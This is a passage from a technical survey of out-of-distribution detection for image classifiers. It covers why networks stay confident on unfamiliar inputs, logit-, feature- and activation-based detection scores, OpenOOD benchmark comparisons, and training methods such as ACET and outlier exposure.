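Their first evidence came from a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes activated about ten features above 1, while images from the other four activated about six. Other studies had already found that new objects tend to have shorter feature vectors, and this count suggested that the vectors are shorter because fewer features activate strongly. The hypothesis is compatible with Müller and Hein's later findings on feature length, because it only requires the features that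 matter to the predicted class to be weaker.

They then tested whether the missing features described the object or its background. To identify the features that respond to the object, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, blurred only the object in each test image, and recorded which activations changed. For the unfamiliar image with the lowest top logit, these features together put the logit about 7.5 below its usual value for that class. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.2 of this.

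Across 857 images of seven new kinds of object, the same group of features explained nearly all the variation in the detection score. In the images the detector scored as most familiar, those features contributed more to the logit than they do on average for the known class, so these new objects had plenty of what the network had learned to recognise.

Dietterich and Guyer also derived predictions from the hypothesis. If detection depends on familiar features, hiding a familiar object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC for separating them from new ones, from 67% to 54%. Learning more features should also improve detection, and when they trained a network on 80 additional CIFAR-100 classes alongside the ten known ones, AUROC rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. New objects still produced fewer strong activations than known ones, but the difference now separated the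 two groups better.

Another prediction was that the largest logit would detect OOD inputs better than Mahalanobis distance, which compares features with the class averages and adjusts for how much they normally vary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that tested this, the largest logit had an AUROC of 88.3% and Mahalanobis distance had 59.7%. More recent results do not support this as a general rule. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 94.8% for a CIFAR-10 detector based mainly on Mahalanobis distance, using features from two layers. The comparison is imperfect because that detector was also trained on some OOD examples, including house numbers.

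The hypothesis explains why a photograph of a familiar object next to a new one is hard to flag. The familiar object provides all the features required for a high maximum logit, so the new object has little effect on the score. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. A single new object can cause the same problem if it resembles a known one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse new categories with very similar known ones at high confidence.

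Even an object that looks nothing like the known classes may be misclassified. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on supervised classifiers, describes a cat-and-dog classifier that confidently misclassifies an aeroplane, and argues that there is no simple fix. Training on the 80 extra classes can reduce overlap, but it does not answer that objection because it guarantees nothing about a new object outside all 90 classes.

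### Null-space occupancy

Discarded information also matters when the correct answer is still one of the known classes. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) studied networks that lose accuracy on familiar classes in a new setting, such as rotated digits or artistic versions of ImageNet objects. In networks trained on five datasets, they traced some of these errors to inputs that partly occupy the null space of the features learned from the original setting. Performance in the new setting consistently improved when they kept only the hidden-layer directions that gave the highest training accuracy.

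That improvement suggests that the null space is only approximate. Removing a component in the exact null space of a weight matrix could not change any answer, because that component has no effect on the next layer. But a direction that the training data hardly uses can still have nonzero weights, and an unfamiliar input with a large component along it would then disturb the later layers.

The part of an input that lies in the network's null space does not consistently raise or lower confidence. Confidence depends on the part of the input that the network uses, as shown by the example of the three-unit network with an unused third input.

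*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi and colleagues, 2026) examines the null space of a classifier's output layer, which is the part of the features that the layer ignores. The paper constructs images that the classifier treats as equivalent and describes their differences in words. In a ResNet-50, the null space contained some attributes relevant to the class. A transformer pretrained without labels, using DINO, kept the meaning of the class more stable across equivalent images.

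A detector that uses the features can recover this lost information and catch some OOD inputs whose logits look normal. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, point out that if the features of a familiar input and an OOD input differ only in the null space of the last layer, any score computed from the logits is the same for both. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split the features into a part that strongly influences the output and a part that has very little effect on it. The second part distinguished far-OOD inputs from familiar ones better than the complete features did.

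### Feature collapse

Training can create overlap by removing differences that the classes do not need. If every training image is an X-ray, a network can diagnose them without representing the fact that they are X-rays. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, analysed this using mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They assumed that training finds features $z$ that contain everything needed to predict the label $y$ and minimise

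$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of predicting the label against the cost of keeping information about the input. Suppose that all training images come from one domain and that the properties $x_d$ identifying the domain are independent of those identifying the class. The theorem then gives $I(x_d; z) = 0$, so the features retain nothing about the domain.

The paper acknowledges that real training may not reach this optimum, and its experiments show a partial loss of information. Models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which is very poor for such an obvious difference, but features with no information about the difference would have given about 95%. The theorem also concerns the distribution of training images, so by itself it doesn't determine how the features respond to kinds of image absent from that distribution.

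The same group measured this loss in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026). They trained ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight single-domain image collections, such as tissue slides or satellite images. For six of the eight, the effective number of directions in which the features varied roughly equaled the number of classes. Features from the rock and household waste collections varied in many more directions, probably because images within each class differed so much.

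The theorem bounds how far apart the scores of familiar and OOD inputs can be. If the two kinds of input have similar features within the few class directions and very little feature energy outside them, neither the logits nor common distance measures can separate them well. The experiments suggest that some distinguishing information usually remains. In 38 of 40 comparisons, OOD features had more energy outside the class directions than familiar features did.

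A small surviving signal is easy to miss. Suppose two familiar images typically differ by 10 along the class directions and by 0.1 along some other direction. If an OOD image differs from a familiar one by 10 along the class directions and by 1 along the other, the difference in that other direction is ten times the usual size, but the total distance only rises from about 10.00 to 10.05. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes missed detections of simple images and sensor noise to this masking. Mahalanobis distance can correct for it by dividing by the normal variation in each direction, but practical versions limit the correction to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero.

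Making class clusters tighter can therefore make OOD inputs harder to detect. Ray added a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards their average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 improved, but the average AUROC for detecting OOD inputs fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. The drop is small, and the OOD inputs included random noise as well as images, so this is modest evidence for a general effect.

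Pretraining gives a network features from many domains, but further training on one domain can remove them. The 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on single-domain collections. At the usual threshold, the resulting networks accepted 38.9% of images from other domains. By contrast, the 2021 EfficientNet experiment, which also used satellite and medical images, had near-perfect results. The amount of further training may explain part of the difference, since the 2026 paper found that the effective number of feature directions fell as such training continued.

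Leaving the pretrained features unchanged avoids that loss but can make new classes hard to distinguish from known ones in the same domain. In the 2026 experiments, DINOv2, a model pretrained on varied images without labels, accepted as familiar only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images showing new classes from the same domain. Its features separated tissue slides from photographs of food very well but barely separated one kind of tissue from another.

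## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from outputs and activations

A network that is confidently wrong about a house number may still process it in an unusual way. Most detection scores are designed to pick up signs of this in a trained network without changing its weights. Some use only the logits, others use the features, and a few use the summed activations of hidden units in earlier layers. No score can detect a difference that the network has discarded by the layer the score uses.

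### Scores from the logits

The simplest detection score is confidence itself, which the literature calls maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The energy score also uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}.$$

With this sign, a higher value means a more familiar input. Suppose a photograph of a truck gives the logits 8, 2 and 1, and a house number gives 4, −2 and −3. The top logit exceeds the others by 6 and 7 for both images, so confidence is 99.7% for both. Their energies are 8.003 and 4.003, so any threshold between those values separates them.

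Energy is closely related to the largest logit. The top class has probability $p_{\max} = e^{f_{\max}}/e^{E}$, so

$$E = f_{\max} - \log p_{\max}.$$

The last term adds at most $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes, and almost nothing when the network is confident. Energy and the largest logit should therefore rank inputs similarly, and benchmark results are consistent with this. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports average AUROCs of 90.0% and 89.9% for the two scores on a CIFAR-10 network.

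Energy can do worse than confidence when two high logits tie, because the tie lowers confidence but raises energy. In the original three-unit network, the point (2, 2) has logits of 6, 6 and 0, which give a confidence of 49.9% and an energy of 6.7. The centre of a training cluster has a confidence of 90.9% and an energy of 3.1. Judged by confidence, (2, 2) is therefore less familiar than the cluster centre, but judged by energy it is more familiar.

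Temperature scaling gives a third kind of score, because with more than two classes it can change how confidence ranks inputs. The logits (3, 0, 0) give 90.9% confidence and (8, 6, 0) give 88.1%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 changes these to 40.3% and 44.1%, which reverses the order. A high temperature makes the score depend less on the top logit's lead over the second-highest and more on its average lead over all classes. ODIN, a detector from 2018, combines a temperature with a slight change to the pixels meant to widen the gap in scores between familiar and OOD inputs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* collects benchmark figures in which ODIN raises the AUROC on far-OOD images from 85.2% to 89.5% for an ImageNet network but lowers it from 90.7% to 88.0% for a CIFAR-10 network.

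### Distances between features

Two inputs with different features can have identical logits, so the features offer more to work with. Mahalanobis distance summarises the training features of each class $k$ by their average $\mu_k$, and all classes share one covariance matrix $S$, which describes how much features normally vary in each direction. For an input with features $z$, the detector computes

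$$M_k(z) = (z - \mu_k)^\top S^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

and takes the smallest value over the classes. This is the same as fitting a bell-shaped density to each class, since the log-density is $-M_k/2$ plus a constant.

The method works poorly when there are many classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its AUROC on near-OOD images is 55.4%, barely above chance. A variant called RMDS also fits a single density to all the training features and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class, so that deviations unrelated to any class count for less. RMDS reaches 77.0% on the same images.

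Nearest-neighbour (KNN) detection stores the features of training examples and measures how far a new input's features are from the closest of them, usually after scaling every feature vector to length 1. It makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters, but it has to search the stored features for every input, and the store grows with the training set.

A third approach finds the subspace in which the training features mostly lie. If $P$ is the projection onto that subspace, the length of the remainder, $r = \lVert (I-P)z \rVert$, measures how far the features $z$ lie from it. ViM combines $r$ with the logits and ranks inputs by $E - \alpha r$, where the constant $\alpha$ puts the two terms on a similar scale.

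These scores give conflicting results on the enlarged network from earlier sections, whose fourth unit is off for all training data. Each distance in the table is the Euclidean distance to the nearest cluster centre, and the training subspace consists of the first three feature coordinates.

| Input | Confidence | Energy | Feature distance | Distance at unit length | Outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
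| (1, −0.5), a training centre | 90.9% | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | 47.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, −2) | 99.999% | 12.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | over 99.99% | 20.0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| (1, −0.9) | 90.9% | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The energy score flags (0.2, −0.1), whose feature vector is short, but rates (4, −2) and (2, 2) as more familiar than the training centre. Plain distance flags all three. Scaling features to unit length makes them identical for every point on the ray through the centre, so distance no longer flags (4, −2). The subspace test flags only (2, 2), which activates the fourth unit. The last input has the same features as the training centre, so no score flags it.

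### ReAct and clipped activations

In *ReAct* (2021), Sun, Guo and Li proposed changing the features before computing the score. They found that in an ImageNet ResNet-50, average activations were nearly the same for all features on familiar images but varied widely between features on OOD images, with sharp peaks at a few.

ReAct cuts off those peaks by replacing each activation $z_i$ with $\min(z_i, c)$, then recomputes the logits and the energy. The limit $c$ is the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data. This reduced the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. Classification accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid that loss by using the original activations to label any input it accepts. Setting $c$ at the 65th percentile instead raised FPR95 to 74.6%, which is higher than without clipping.

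This is compatible with reports that OOD inputs have shorter feature vectors, because length depends on all the features together, while one feature with a large weight can dominate a logit. Suppose a class gives weight 4 to the first of ten features and 0.5 to each of the others. A familiar image activates all ten at 0.9. An OOD image activates the first at 2.5 and the rest at 0.2.

| Image | Feature length | Logit | Logit after clipping at 1 |
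|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.85 | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| OOD | 2.57 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The OOD image has the feature vector with the smaller norm but the higher logit, and clipping reverses the order of the logits. An image can therefore have weak activation overall and a few excessively high peaks.

However, neither pattern holds for every network. Müller and Hein found no general shortening across ImageNet models, and the peaks also depend on the network. In tests by Park and colleagues on ImageNet, ReAct raised the AUROC of the energy score from 84.8% to 87.4% with a ResNeXt but lowered it from 92.8% to 84.9% with a RegNet, though both are convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues proved that clipping reduces OOD activations more than familiar ones when the OOD activations are more variable and more skewed towards high values, but they took the skew as an observed fact and did not explain its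 cause.

Later methods reshape the features in other ways. ASH removes the smallest activations and simplifies or rescales the rest, and SCALE relies on rescaling. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the energy by a factor computed from the layer just before the features. A convolutional network applies each filter at many positions in an image, which gives a grid of values called a channel, and averages each grid to obtain one feature. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of every channel, clips each number at a limit, and adds them up:

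$$\gamma(x) = \sum_{i} \min(s_i(x), c), \qquad \text{score} = \gamma(x)\, E(x).$$

In the ten-feature example, with channel means and a limit of 1, $\gamma$ is 9 for the familiar image and 2.8 for the OOD image. If we use the clipped logits in place of the energies, multiplying by $\gamma$ raises the ratio of the familiar score to the OOD score from 1.6 to 5.0. This multiplication helps only if familiar images have larger clipped totals, so its success is indirect evidence that OOD activations are weaker after clipping.

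Combining Catalyst with ReAct improves on ReAct alone. With an ImageNet ResNet-50, the combination lowered average FPR95 over four collections from 30.8% to 17.0%, compared with 21.9% for SCALE. With a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it lowered FPR95 from 29.8% to 13.2%. Hassan and colleagues attribute the gains to information that averaging destroys. This explanation fits the CIFAR-10 result, where channel maxima worked better than means, but not the ImageNet result, where the best version used channel means, which are the features themselves.

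The extra computation is less than 0.01% of a forward pass. But the gains over SCALE were marginal on the harder task of telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones. The experiments covered only convolutional networks. They also used different OOD datasets from those in OpenOOD, so the figures are not comparable with the benchmark results below.

### Boxes around activation patterns

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* (BBAS) can separate (1, −0.9) from the training centre because it uses the totals before ReLU is applied. It divides the training examples of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored total in each cluster, which form the limits of a box. For a new input, the detector counts how many totals lie outside each box for the predicted class and takes the lowest count. A second version adds up how far the totals fall outside their limits.

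Suppose the examples in the three-unit network's first cluster fill the square within 0.1 of (1, −0.5) in each coordinate. The three totals then range from 0.9 to 1.1, from −0.6 to −0.4 and from −0.7 to −0.3. The detector flags both (1, −0.9) and (4, −2). At (1, −0.9) the totals are 1, −0.9 and −0.1, so two of them are outside their ranges, by a combined 0.5. At (4, −2) all three are outside, by a combined 5.6.

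Within one linear region, every total is an affine function of the input, so the limits of a box are flat boundaries and the inputs it accepts there form a convex set. If the lower and upper limits have opposite signs for $n$ units, the box can cover up to $2^n$ activation patterns. To keep boxes small, the method for fully connected networks groups examples whose patterns differ in few units. The examples in a group then also have similar affine maps, because when two patterns differ in one unit, the difference between their matrices $V$ has rank one. In the three-unit network, $V_A$ and $V_B$ differ in a single entry.

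The paper proves that if the first layer's weight matrix has no null space, a box around examples from one region accepts only a bounded set of inputs. An input scaled up far enough then always leaves the box, even though softmax confidence approaches 100%. Without that condition, the guarantee fails. For example, if the network had a third input that no unit used, (1, −0.5, 500) would stay within every limit. The paper considers the condition almost always true, but a fully connected layer with fewer units than pixels cannot satisfy it.

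For image classifiers, the method monitors the share of positions at which each channel is on, along with the channel's lowest and highest totals. It divides these totals by the length of the vector they form, which discards overall scale, so the proof no longer applies. When the classifier is undecided between classes, another version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by their softmax probabilities. On ImageNet, this averaging raised the count's far-OOD AUROC from 91.8% to 95.1%.

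Using features from earlier layers can improve detection of far-OOD inputs but worsen detection of near-OOD inputs. For a CIFAR-100 network, adding the last three convolutional layers of each block to the features raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Early layers respond to the unusual edges and patterns in far-OOD images such as house numbers and textures, but near-OOD photographs of new objects lack these features.

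The method needs little time or memory. Building the boxes for CIFAR-100 took 60 seconds, including 46 seconds to run the training images through the network. Ordinary computation on the whole test set took 4 seconds, and scoring added 0.8 seconds. The number of boxes per class is the square root of the number of examples, so CIFAR-100 needs at most 22 per class, or 2,200 in total. A nearest-neighbour detector may have to store 50,000 feature vectors for the same network.

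### Local flatness

Park and colleagues measured how sharply a network's energy curves as its weights change, and found more curvature on OOD inputs. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the total curvature was about 26,800 on familiar images, 46,500 on near-OOD images and 61,300 on far-OOD images. Because measuring this takes a lot of computation, their detector, FOLD, uses the curvature of the energy with respect to the features instead.

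This says nothing about the size or shape of linear regions. Inside a region the logits are affine and have no curvature, so all of it comes from the exponentials in the energy. With $w_k$ as the output weights of class $k$, the total curvature is

$$\operatorname{tr} H = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_k p_k w_k \Big\rVert^2,$$

which is the spread of the class weight vectors around their average when each counts in proportion to its softmax probability. If one class has nearly all the probability, the spread is almost zero and the score indicates a familiar input.

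In the three-unit network the formula reduces to $9\,(1 - \sum_k p_k^2)$. The score is 1.5 at the training centre and 5.7 at (0.2, −0.1), but only 0.0002 at (4, −2), so a scaled-up input looks exceptionally familiar. To counter this, FOLD first divides the features by $\lVert z \rVert^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ only their direction affects the score, so (4, −2) scores the same as the centre and FOLD still cannot reject it.

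If all the class weight vectors have the same length and are evenly spread out, the formula reduces to a multiple of $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which depends only on the softmax probabilities. Much of FOLD's advantage may then come from rescaling the features, not from curvature. The benchmark results support this. On CIFAR-10, unit-length features raise the average AUROC of plain confidence from 89.8% to 92.0%, and FOLD reaches 92.5%. On ImageNet-200, the best partial rescaling gives 88.3% for confidence and 88.7% for FOLD.

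Park and colleagues found that the best amount of rescaling varies, with $\alpha$ near 1 for CIFAR and near 0.2 for ImageNet. Full rescaling on ImageNet-200 cut FOLD's AUROC to 62.2%, because feature length there helps to separate familiar images from OOD ones. With $\alpha$ chosen using a separate set of OOD images, FOLD averaged 87.2% over four training collections, and 87.9% when combined with ReAct, compared with 86.2% for KNN. An automatic version replaces those OOD images with stand-ins, made by removing the correct class's logit from familiar examples. It also averaged 86.2%, so its main advantage over KNN is that it needs less computation. FOLD needs almost no preparation, and scoring takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass.

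A theorem in the paper shows that, in a two-class model with bell-shaped clusters, OOD inputs have at least as much curvature on average as familiar ones. The theorem assumes that the OOD clusters lie no further out than the familiar ones along the direction that separates the classes, so it doesn't cover inputs whose long feature vectors produce extreme confidence.

### Near and far results on OpenOOD

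Comparing detectors fairly requires the same networks, images and tuning rules. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provided these for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and the full ImageNet-1K. Detectors may be tuned on a separate set of OOD images, but the classes in that set must not appear in the test.

The benchmark divides OOD images for the CIFAR networks into near and far groups by their content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so the benchmark divides the OOD collections for ImageNet networks by how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD images are therefore harder for these networks partly by construction. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked images. The far group contains photographs of plants from iNaturalist, textures, and the varied OpenImage-O collection.

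The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and for a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T transformer trained on ImageNet-1K. Most of the figures come from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, but those for SCALE on Swin-T are averages of results in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). GEN is another score computed from the softmax probabilities. The BBAS row uses the count averaged over classes.

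| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: near | Far | ImageNet, ResNet-50: near | Far | ImageNet, Swin-T: near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| GEN | 88.2 | 91.4 | 76.9 | 89.8 | 79.0 | 91.0 |
| RMDS | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 92.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 89.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 93.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
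| SCALE | 84.8 | 86.4 | 81.4 | 96.5 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| BBAS | 90.7 | 94.5 | 78.6 | 95.1 | 83.0 | 93.0 |

SCALE scores best in both ImageNet columns for the ResNet-50, but it does worse than plain confidence on CIFAR-10 and on Swin-T. ASH ranks second on far-OOD images with the ResNet-50 but falls below chance with Swin-T, even though both networks were trained on the same images. This is probably because these methods suit the non-negative features that ReLU produces, while a transformer's features can be negative. BBAS is the most consistent of the eight methods. But on Swin-T it uses only the last block's output, and that network has no exact linear regions, so the geometric argument for boxes can't explain its success there.

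With the ResNet-50, SCALE reduces FPR95 on far-OOD images to 16.5%, from 51.5% for plain confidence, the method Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016. On near-OOD images, FPR95 falls only from 65.7% to 59.8%. Plain confidence still beats KNN and ViM on near-OOD images for both ImageNet networks.

The training recipe affects how detectors rank, even when the architecture and training images are fixed. Krumpl and colleagues studied 56 versions of ResNet-50 and found that ReAct and SCALE lost the most detection performance as classification accuracy rose above that of the standard recipe. GEN hardly changed, and neither did GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers. They attribute the losses to techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. These techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so familiar and OOD inputs overlap more. A detector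 chosen for one ResNet-50 may therefore work poorly on a more accurate one.

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no detector performs best on every dataset. They also ran a test in which detectors had to reject new classes but accept known ones under covariate shift, such as a blurred photo of a dog. All the methods they tried did significantly worse on this test than on the standard one.

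Benchmarks that draw OOD images from other collections may also reward detectors for detecting differences between the collections. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds its test from ImageNet's own validation set, which should make that shortcut less useful.

### What pretrained models change

Detectors built on models pretrained on large, varied collections identify far-OOD inputs almost perfectly in some tests. The CLIP-based detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* separates handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 100.0%, while KNN on a ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 reaches 94.3%. The gap narrows when the OOD images come from CIFAR-100, where the CLIP detector reaches 91.8% and KNN 89.7%. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 is OOD, the CLIP detector's FPR95 is 60.1%.

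On ImageNet, the ranking of the detectors even reverses between far and near images. *Vendi Novelty Scores* introduces a detector called VNS and tests it on a Swin-T trained as an ordinary classifier. At the usual threshold, VNS accepts 42.9% of texture images, which are far from ImageNet, and 41.9% of NINCO images, which are near it. The CLIP detector accepts 18.2% and 60.9%. Even GEN, which needs only the Swin-T's softmax probabilities, accepts just 48.0% of NINCO images. Broad pretraining evidently makes textures easy to distinguish from ImageNet objects, but does not by itself make neighbouring categories easier to tell apart.

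Some detectors for pretrained models don't use class labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) leaves the pretrained network unchanged and uses only the distribution of its features on familiar data. Its tests include distinguishing ImageNet-200 images from those in SSB-hard and NINCO, and detecting requests to a text-based assistant that fall outside the known types.

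"Out-of-distribution" also means something different for these models. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has had no house numbers in its training data, whereas CLIP's very probably included many. A CLIP-based detector that rejects a house number has therefore shown that it can identify images outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but not that it can identify inputs that are new to the network. A good score on a standard benchmark is little evidence of how such a model would respond to something absent from its pretraining data.

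## Training a network to be unsure away from its data

Instead of adding a detector to a finished network, designers can change the training so that confidence itself falls on unfamiliar inputs. The simplest way is to add a second term to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\mathcal{P}(f(z))\bigr].$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term averages a penalty $\mathcal{P}$ over unfamiliar inputs $z$ from a source the designer chooses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The penalty is lowest when the network assigns probability $1/K$ to each of the $K$ classes.

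Equal probabilities are a cautious target because they minimise the worst-case loss when nothing is known about an input's true class, as Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) prove in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 whichever class is right. Assigning 99% to one class and splitting the remaining 1% evenly among the others gives a loss of 0.01 if that class is right and 6.8 if it is wrong. Unequal probabilities can still make sense for an object related to a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a network trained to recognise trucks.

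### Noise images and the worst case near them

Hein and colleagues' method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), used noise as the unfamiliar input and the logarithm of the confidence as the penalty. They filled half of each training batch with noise, which they made by either shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random. They then blurred the noise and stretched its contrast, which gave it smoother patches than plain static.

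Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training), penalises the worst case near each noise image:

$$\max_{\lVert u - z\rVert_\infty \le 0.3} \mathcal{P}(f(u)).$$

For every noise image $z$, a 40-step search looks for the most confidently classified image $u$ that differs from $z$ by at most 0.3 in any pixel value. Training therefore takes about as much compute as standard adversarial training. The table gives average confidence for the CIFAR-10 networks of 2018. The worst-case row comes from a 200-step search.

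| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst case near noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Test error was 8.87% for the first two networks and 8.44% for ACET, so accuracy did not fall. CEDA brought confidence on noise down to its minimum, but the search found nearby images that the network classified with near certainty. ACET removed almost all of those. It also cut FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3% to 11.8%, although its training had included no house numbers.

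Neither method helped on CIFAR-100 or classroom photographs. The difficulty seems to be that these images resemble the training images. A network can learn to recognise noise without learning to distinguish similar objects, such as a bus and a truck. Photographs are not difficult in themselves, since ACET lowered a house-number network's confidence on classrooms from 72.2% to 14.8%. A digit network's confidence also fell much more on clothing (from 65.4% to 23.9%) than on handwritten letters (from 82.1% to 75.2%), which look more like digits.

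An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the scaling theorem still applies to it. The median factor by which a noise image had to be scaled up to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 for house numbers. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. For handwritten digits it rose from 1.5 to $3 \times 10^{15}$, which is finite but too large to matter in practice. Of the scaled CIFAR-10 images forced back into the valid pixel range, 3.4% still received more than 95% confidence, compared with 99.9% under ordinary training.

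### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with real images. For the CIFAR networks these came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after they had removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Their penalty is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's output:

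$$\mathcal{P}(f(z)) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z).$$

Cross-entropy to the uniform distribution has its minimum in the same place as the CEDA penalty, but its gradient is much larger when the network is extremely confident. At 99.9% confidence with ten classes, the gradient with respect to the top logit is about 0.9, against 0.001 for CEDA. The larger gradient should help in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, who mostly started from finished networks and trained them for ten more passes through the data.

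Training with outliers raised the average AUROC across many OOD collections from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for a scene classifier. A classifier of newsgroup posts, trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, improved from 82.7% to 97.7%. The training also helped networks detect inputs unlike the outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. When the researchers instead used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the distortion and detected new kinds of OOD input no better than before.

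Training on real outliers also helped where noise had failed. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) reports that, for a network trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 87.3% to 95.3%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose only from 78.6% to 81.6%. The first gain may overstate the benefit, because deleting the CIFAR images from a web collection leaves other photographs of the same kinds of object, so some CIFAR-100 classes were probably not new to the network.

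Training on outliers can reduce feature overlap in the same way as training on the 80 additional classes that Dietterich and Guyer used. Neither method guarantees less overlap for other unfamiliar objects.

### Outliers made by optimal transport

Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, build outliers from the training images themselves. An autoencoder first compresses each small image into a code of 256 numbers, from which it can roughly reconstruct the image. Optimal transport then matches a cloud of random points to these codes. Every code receives an equal share of the cloud, and the average squared distance between a point and its code is as small as possible. The solution sends a point $v$ to the code $y_i$ with the largest value of

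$$y_i \cdot v + h_i,$$

where the offsets $h_i$ adjust the shares. This cuts the cloud into convex cells, one per training image.

At the boundary between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another. The method keeps the 10% of boundaries with the widest angle between the two codes. At each of these, it blends the two codes and decodes the result into an image, which may look like part dog and part cat. These blended images fill half of each training batch, and training penalizes the network for assigning them uneven probabilities.

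No theorem in the paper connects such boundaries to a classifier's confidence, but the experiments support choosing them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave the blends an average confidence of 91.3%, so it was overconfident on them. Blends from randomly chosen boundaries were less effective at reducing confidence on OOD images.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on house numbers and from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100. The drop on CIFAR-100 was much larger than with noise training, but it hardly helped detection. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 improved from 65.0% to 63.4%, while AUROC worsened from 88.4% to 87.2%. Presumably the network also became less confident on many CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose from 5.8% to 7.5%.

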